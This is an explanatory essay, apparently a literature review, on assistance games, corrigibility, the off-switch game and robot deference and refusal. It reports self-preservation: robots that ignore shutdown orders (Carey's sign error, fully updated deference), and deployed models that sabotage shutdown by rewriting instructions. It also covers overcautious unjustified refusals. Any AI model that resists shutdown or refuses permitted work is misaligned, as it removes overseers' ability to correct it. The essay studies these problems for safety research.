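They describe the pragmatic robot as corrigible, or open to correction, because the human can steer it to any of the goals. This sense of "corrigible" is narrower than one in which the robot lets people switch it off.

### When the person is not teaching

The pragmatic robot depends on the person using the signal. Suppose that 20% of users want the wide shape, that the robot knows this, and that nobody makes mistakes. The pair then completes the right shape this often:

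| | Robot assumes the person works alone | Robot assumes the person is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| Person teaches | 80% | 100% |

The robot does worst when it assumes that users are teaching it and they are not. Half of the users who want the tall shape place their block at the side without intending it as a signal, and the robot infers that they want the wide shape.

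In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) proved that this ordering holds in every game where the players share a reward. A literal human acts as if alone, and a literal robot assumes that the human does so. The proof has three steps. A pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot help. A pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. A literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic one cannot help. Mistaking a literal human for a pedagogic one is therefore never better than the reverse mistake, and is usually worse.

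They also tested the two robots on behaviour that other researchers had recorded from 60 people. The participants moved through a grid of coloured tiles to a goal, and each of three colours could be safe or lose the participant two points. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. Each robot had to infer which of the eight combinations of safe and dangerous colours was true. As the proof predicted, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic robot even with people who were teaching, though that difference was not significant.

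Part of the explanation is that people vary. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the participants in the teaching condition. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell only to 90%, still better than the literal robot's. Real people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicted people better did not help. A model can predict behaviour more accurately but infer goals less accurately if it improves on actions that already reveal the goal while getting worse at distinguishing goals when the action is ambiguous. This suggests that better behavioural prediction will not automatically produce better alignment.

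Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, even with an inaccurate model, pragmatic reasoning makes the robot respond more to what people do and so gives them more control. The block game supports this. The 20% who want the wide shape never get it from the literal robot, whatever they do, whereas everyone has an action that works with the pragmatic robot, although some people may not know which one. The reply changes the standard from average accuracy to control and does not refute Milli and Dragan's experimental result. For safety, control may well be the better standard, if people can learn the signals before a mistake does serious harm.

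### Building houses in Minecraft

Most earlier work on assistance games used about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. Each player can place or break blocks in a grid of 1,100 positions. An action earns a point if it brings the house closer to the plan and loses a point if it takes it further away.

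A standard reinforcement-learning method, PPO, mostly failed. Early in training the assistant had little information about the plan, so most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself.

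Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which looks ahead by simulating possible moves. AlphaZero can do this because it is given the rules and the score. An assistant isn't given the human's plan or next move, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both, along with which actions look promising and how well the game is going. The network predicts the plan by estimating how likely each type of block is at each position. The program then uses all these estimates to simulate the consequences of each action.

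The simulated human needed 179 actions with this assistant and 245 alone, and the assistant built about 26% of the house. Another assistant, which learned by imitating human players, reduced the count only to 241. The researchers then recruited 16 people, who each built the same house alone and with three assistants. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human player 4.0. Participants were impressed that after they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others.

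The researchers needed a simulated human to train the assistant, and they compared eight models. Five appear below with the real participants. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicts the moves of people building alone.

| Model of the human | Prediction error | House complete after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising (PPO) | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Reward-maximising (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
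| Imitation of people building alone | 2.11 | 8% | 58% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation plus planning | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The PPO model approximates the noisily rational human that much of this field relies on. It was the worst at predicting people and built far too quickly. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models also performed worst across the simulated humans. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation and planning, even though the recordings came from only five people. So a usable model of human behaviour may not need much data, at least when the task is narrow.

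Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with imitation, the first stage of the usual RLHF process, rather than with full RLHF, because raters would struggle to judge single moves such as stepping left instead of up. Their experiment shows that an assistance game can produce a useful helper in a large environment, but not that this helper is better or more honest than one trained with RLHF.

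### Learning over many rounds and asking for help

AssistanceZero learns with a simulated partner before it works with real people. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead examines whether two players can learn to cooperate as they play. In each round, the human sees a goal and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for this setting. Over time, the pair earns at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every such game, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. This limit applies to the worst case, so it does not conflict with the exact solutions for action-separable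 games.

The guarantee requires the human to follow an algorithm too, repeatedly computing a plan for both players and carrying out the human's half. This is a practical weakness because no ordinary user will do it.

A robot could also depend less on a model of the person by asking. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes at varying distances from a laptop. The robot cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was paying attention to something else. The usual model makes this worse by giving the person one level of reliability for every feature of the task. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own reliability parameter $\beta$, look for relevant features that vary widely between demonstrations, and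 have the robot name them when it asks for more demonstrations.

In their study, 12 people taught a real robot arm under three conditions. Explanations that named the uncertain feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for more demonstrations without an explanation lowered it by 0.018, and first showing people the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. The difference is statistically clear but small. The researchers ensured that the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested whether explanations help people teach. Only the simulations tested whether the robot could identify that feature itself. The method requires a list that already contains every relevant feature.

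### Whether there is a utility function to infer

All these methods assume that a reward function can express the person's goal. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) rejects this assumption for human values in general, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function puts all outcomes in a single order, so if Berlin is right, no such function can fully represent what people value. An assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. A noisily rational model would treat someone torn between two values as making mistakes.

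Spizzirri adds that behaviour is ambiguous evidence about values, since the same choice could express a moral commitment, a passing whim or a misunderstanding. He also argues that a powerful system will change the world in which people formed their values, and perhaps what words like "consent" mean. One reply he considers is that a designer could keep several objectives separate instead of adding them up, but he objects that the system still has to choose one action. Another is that a designer could keep updating the system's model of human values. Spizzirri thinks this is the right direction, but notes that each update still gives the system a fixed target until the next one. He grants that assistance games improve on ordinary IRL by representing uncertainty.

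The objection matters much less for bounded tasks. Someone with a house plan does have a goal, and Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor from outside. Human decision-makers also have to choose between values with no common measure, so that difficulty alone cannot show that a machine should not help. His point about systems that change people is harder to answer. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow the human's preferences to change from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins. They prove that learning has fundamental limits when preferences can respond to earlier rounds, and an assistant that people use every day is likely to influence what they want.

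In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train a language-model assistant without inferring a reward. The assistant is trained to increase a person's ability to make the changes they want, and to step aside at important decisions. In a study of 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. This shows that an assistant can be useful without starting from a complete account of someone's goals, but it doesn't settle Spizzirri's objection, since a designer still has to decide which abilities count.

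### Assistance games for language models

In conversation, the main practical question is when to ask and when to act. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure what a request means, and the right action has a value of 1 and the wrong one 0. Asking a question that settles the matter raises the expected value from 0.7 to 1, so the assistant should ask if the inconvenience to the user is less than 0.3. If the user can easily correct a mistake afterwards, acting first may be better, because the user has to step in only 30% of the time.

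*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turned this reasoning into a "conversational assistance game". Its method, REVOIR, has a language model write down several guesses about the user's intent, simulate the user's answers to possible questions, and ask only when the expected benefit outweighs the downside of asking. On simulated household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering test, giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think generally led them to ask fewer questions, so greater reasoning ability does not automatically make a model check what its user wants.

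REVOIR looks only one step ahead, and its users were language models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave the assistant a different model of the user from the one that simulated the user in the test, which makes the result more convincing, but they have not yet tried REVOIR with real users. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) applies a similar idea to training. Its assistant holds a long conversation with a user whose requirements it cannot see, and training rewards success at the task and penalizes long messages and extra turns.

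Researchers have shown that language models can use the reasoning of an assistance game to ask simulated users better questions. The Minecraft study had real users but no language model, and the empowerment study had both but did not infer anyone's goal. None of the three studies tested whether assistance games remove the incentive to deceive that Laidlaw and colleagues see in RLHF. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose giving the assistant a hidden task, with one model playing the user and another, which knows the task, judging the result. An assistant that fooled only the user would still score badly, but it could score well by fooling the judge, so the proposal works only if the judge is harder to deceive than a human rater.

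## When a robot should defer to a person

An assistant that asks a question still decides for itself what to do with the answer. Safety also depends on whether people can overrule it when its own estimate supports a different action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual mode by accident.

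Obedience means doing what a person ordered. Deference means leaving a decision to the person even though the machine could act on its own estimate. A robot can defer without being given an order, for example by proposing a plan and waiting for the person to decide. A corrigible system is open to correction, which in Critch and Krueger's ARCHES includes not working against its operators to prevent a shutdown. A robot can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a robot that obeys an order to disable its own off switch stops being corrigible, and a robot that ignores most everyday orders might still shut down whenever someone presses the button.

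### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve the goal while it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked what would give it a reason to leave the switch alone. Their robot tries to maximise a human's utility and is considering one action. The human knows the action's value, $U_a$, but the robot does not. The robot can:

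- act at once, which is worth $U_a$
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it (worth $U_a$) or switches the robot off (worth 0)

A rational human allows the action only when it would do some good. By waiting, the robot therefore keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones. Its incentive to wait, compared with its next best choice, is

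$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U_a \mid U_a>0]\Pr(U_a>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U_a \mid U_a<0]\Pr(U_a<0)\,\big\}$$

The first term is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that $\Delta$ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive if the robot also thinks the action could be good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the human might make a mistake.

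The result also requires the robot to treat the human's decision as evidence. If the switch were triggered at random, waiting would produce a mixture of $U_a$ and 0, which is never better than choosing the larger of the two.

Suppose a household robot is considering throwing out a pile of old papers. There is a 90% chance that throwing them out is worth +10 to the owner, and a 10% chance that the pile contains something irreplaceable, in which case throwing it out is worth -50. Acting is worth 4 on average, and deferring to a rational owner is worth 9, because the owner stops the robot in the bad case.

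Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any belief and any pattern of human mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong decision at rate $e$ in both cases, deferring is worth

$$0.9 \times 10 \times (1-e) \;-\; 0.1 \times 50 \times e \;=\; 9 - 14e$$

The robot therefore defers as long as $e$ is below about 36%.

Deferring looks better under the noisily rational model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For a choice between two options, the chance of a mistake is $1/(1+e^{\beta |U_a|})$, so a higher $\beta$ again means fewer mistakes. With $\beta = 0.1$, the owner would wrongly save worthless papers (10 at stake) 27% of the time but would let the robot destroy the irreplaceable ones (50 at stake) less than 1% of the time. Deferring would then be worth about 6.5. But real people may make more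 mistakes when more is at stake, if the most important decisions are also the hardest to understand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch.

### How confidence weakens deference

The main objection to relying on uncertainty is that deference fades as the robot becomes more confident. In the example with the papers, the amounts at stake stay the same and only the robot's belief changes:

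| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a rational owner | Error rate above which the robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.00 | 9.00 | 36% |
| 99% | 9.40 | 9.90 | 4.8% |
| 99.9% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.5% |

If the robot's confidence is justified, not deferring does little harm, since a fallible owner would mostly be stopping good actions. But the robot does the same calculation when its confidence is mistaken. Designers can't solve this by making the robot more uncertain than it should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

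*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a robot's incentive to defer to a person. In its example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or -50. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot use $2 + 52\theta$ instead, so it calculates a value of 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. It also ignores an order to shut down, because it is uncertain about $\theta$ but not about the formula. The losses are so large that no strategy gives the human a positive score on average.

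Carey then tried several repairs. Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown orders restores a positive score, but only if the robot cannot avoid the situations in which the button works. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot switch itself off. Compensating the robot for the reward it loses by shutting down leaves it indifferent, so a trivial benefit can lead it to avoid the button. He concluded that the off-switch theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", and recommended a small, simple shutdown module that programmers could verify and that would work despite errors elsewhere.

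A robot can also stop deferring because it has learned a great deal. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI with three candidate goals. It begins to pursue the first, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that the first goal is wrong. Suppose that a compromise between the other two would score 50 out of 100 on either, while people left to themselves would score 70 on whichever is right. Shutting down is then better than compromising. But the AI may be able to avoid the shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal better than they could, scoring perhaps 95. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged this gap in their game, where the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. They noted that a robot with other sources might disable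 the switch, learn more and then decide.

Defenders of assistance games reply that this resistance does harm only if the AI ends up with the wrong goal. If its initial beliefs assign some probability to people's true goal, and it correctly understands how behaviour reflects goals, learning more brings it closer to what people want. On this view, the real problem is bad starting assumptions, which would threaten almost any approach to alignment.

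Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records a short exchange between Stuart Russell, who founded CHAI and co-wrote the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation behind the objection. Russell argued that a method for learning human values is real progress, just as an algorithm for square roots is better than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. He also said the AI would accept being shut down, for the reasons given in the off-switch paper. Yudkowsky agreed that learning values is easier than writing them all down, but said this doesn't help with shutdown, because an AI that learns the wrong goal from people will still achieve that goal better if it stays on.

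I think the defenders are right that uncertainty helps while a robot still has much to learn and its model is roughly correct. But people want an off switch largely to protect against errors nobody anticipated, including errors in the assumptions a robot uses to learn. Neither Russell's reply nor the theorem provides that protection, so Carey's separate module seems necessary even for a robot that plays an assistance game.

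### Obeying people who make mistakes

Milli and colleagues calculated what would be lost by building a robot that always obeys, which might seem safer than an uncertain robot that may still override people. Their robot receives an order at every step, uses the orders to infer the person's reward function, and can choose a different action. They measure obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order, and its "autonomy advantage" as the extra reward it earns on average compared with following every order.

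They proved that the optimal robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. A rational person's order rules out every reward function under which another action would have been better, so obeying is best under all those that remain. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot eventually learns the true reward function well enough to recognise a bad order, and it gets more reward by disobeying. The robot has more to gain in the long run from disobeying people who make more mistakes, but their orders are noisier evidence, so it takes longer to learn from them.

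This proof assumes that the robot's model is correct. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues gave the robot the wrong list of features, which are the properties of an action that the person cares about. A robot whose list was missing features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose list included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

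A simple case shows why missing features are the more dangerous error. Suppose a robot can move at three speeds, its reward function has speed as the only feature, and the reward must either rise or fall steadily with speed. Its owner orders the middle speed because the motor is noisy at the other two. No reward function available to the robot makes the middle speed best, so it treats the order as a mistake and will never follow it. Adding noise as a feature would make the order reasonable.

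Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for the robot to detect that its list of features is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders while checking how often its own model would have led it to obey a first order. If the rate is well below 100%, the list is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. This improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. However, Carey pointed out that a robot that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one may record both under the same name, predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then always carry out the bad one.

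### Uncertain preferences and ranked priorities

Later researchers replaced the robot's abstract uncertainty with uncertainty from learning. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human first tells the robot which option they prefer in a series of pairs, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The human is boundedly rational and may choose wrongly between options of similar value. Benavoli and colleagues proved that the robot will defer only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. Uncertainty alone is not always sufficient. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Robots that represented their uncertainty made similar decisions whether their calculations were rough or precise.

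A robot that is certain will not defer, even to a rational person, if asking causes any inconvenience. In the earlier example, a robot that is 99.9% confident gains only 0.05 by deferring to a rational owner, so it will not ask if the interruption reduces the payoff by more than that. Many real machines may act without asking and still stop when someone presses the off switch, so for them Benavoli and colleagues go too far in interpreting a failure to defer as disabling the switch.

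*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines people who cannot rank two options. Someone choosing between a better-paid job and one closer to their family may give different answers on different days, depending on which consideration matters more to them at the time. If the robot forces a choice, this rational person appears to make random mistakes, and a robot that is certain about their utility stops deferring. The paper proposes letting people say that the options are incomparable, and having the robot learn several utility functions without merging them. This partly answers Spizzirri's objection to a single utility function. It would also change how companies collect data for RLHF, because raters usually have to pick one of two answers.

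For shutdown itself, the paper instead recommends ranking compliance above the task, so that no amount of task reward could outweigh it. If the robot only received a fixed bonus for complying with a shutdown order, it could earn more by ignoring the order when it had enough tasks to finish. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes a similar recommendation, based on a proof that no single reward function can satisfy all five standard criteria for corrigibility across a broad class of problems. It recommends giving safety goals their own reward functions, which the system consults before the one for the task.

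Strict priorities suit a shutdown order because it is short and clear, but they work badly for broader rules. A car that gave absolute priority to "do not kill" might never drive anywhere, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident.

### Refusal, overtrust and deployed models

Robots that work with the public also need to refuse some orders. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) present a benchmark in which a simulated robot can comply, refuse in several ways, ask for clarification or suggest an alternative. To ground it in human judgements, they asked 54 people to read ten short scenarios, each with a clearly risky request, such as lifting a crate heavier than the robot's limit. For each scenario, participants saw one of three responses, chosen at random, and rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it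 refused out of concern for people, and 6.20 when it refused but offered a safer alternative.

These ratings suggest that a robot can refuse an order without losing people's trust if it explains the refusal well. However, most participants were aged 18 to 24 and lived in Ukraine. Every request was also obviously dangerous, so the ratings don't show how people react when a robot wrongly refuses a harmless order.

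In the simulations, a robot that always complied caused harm on 70% of risky commands, and one that refused above a fixed level of estimated risk caused harm on 26%. A robot trained by reinforcement learning caused harm on 0.5%, but it refused nearly twice as often as the fixed-rule robot, and 22% of its refusals were unjustified, compared with 9% for the fixed rule. In separate runs, removing the options to ask for clarification or suggest alternatives raised the harm rate from 1.7% to 5.0%.

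People may say they distrust unsafe robots and still follow one. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues simulated an emergency with smoke and fire alarms. All 26 participants followed a robot's directions, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. This kind of overtrust undermines the protection that deferring provides in the off-switch game. If the owner of the papers approves everything, deferring is worth 4, the same as acting alone.

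Deployed AI models do not reliably defer to people. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, for instance by rewriting the shutdown instruction. Anthropic has also reported unintended actions by its models in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026).

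The off-switch theorem is consistent with all of this because it applies to a different kind of system, an agent that plans around its uncertainty about a person's utility and treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence about that utility. The usual training of language models guarantees neither property. A model may write that it is unsure what the user wants even though its actions don't depend on a calculation of that uncertainty. Astral Codex Ten also argues that this training has no obvious place for an instruction to be uncertain about human values. Russell replied that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program, and AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, is a working example of this.

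A model could also learn to accept shutdown without playing an assistance game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Christiano's proposal to reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown, in the hope that corrigibility becomes a stable habit. Developers would then have to test whether the habit holds up in new situations, since the off-switch theorem doesn't cover it. Schlatter and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it would. Most models they tested were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than in the user's message, although models are supposed to give the system prompt priority.
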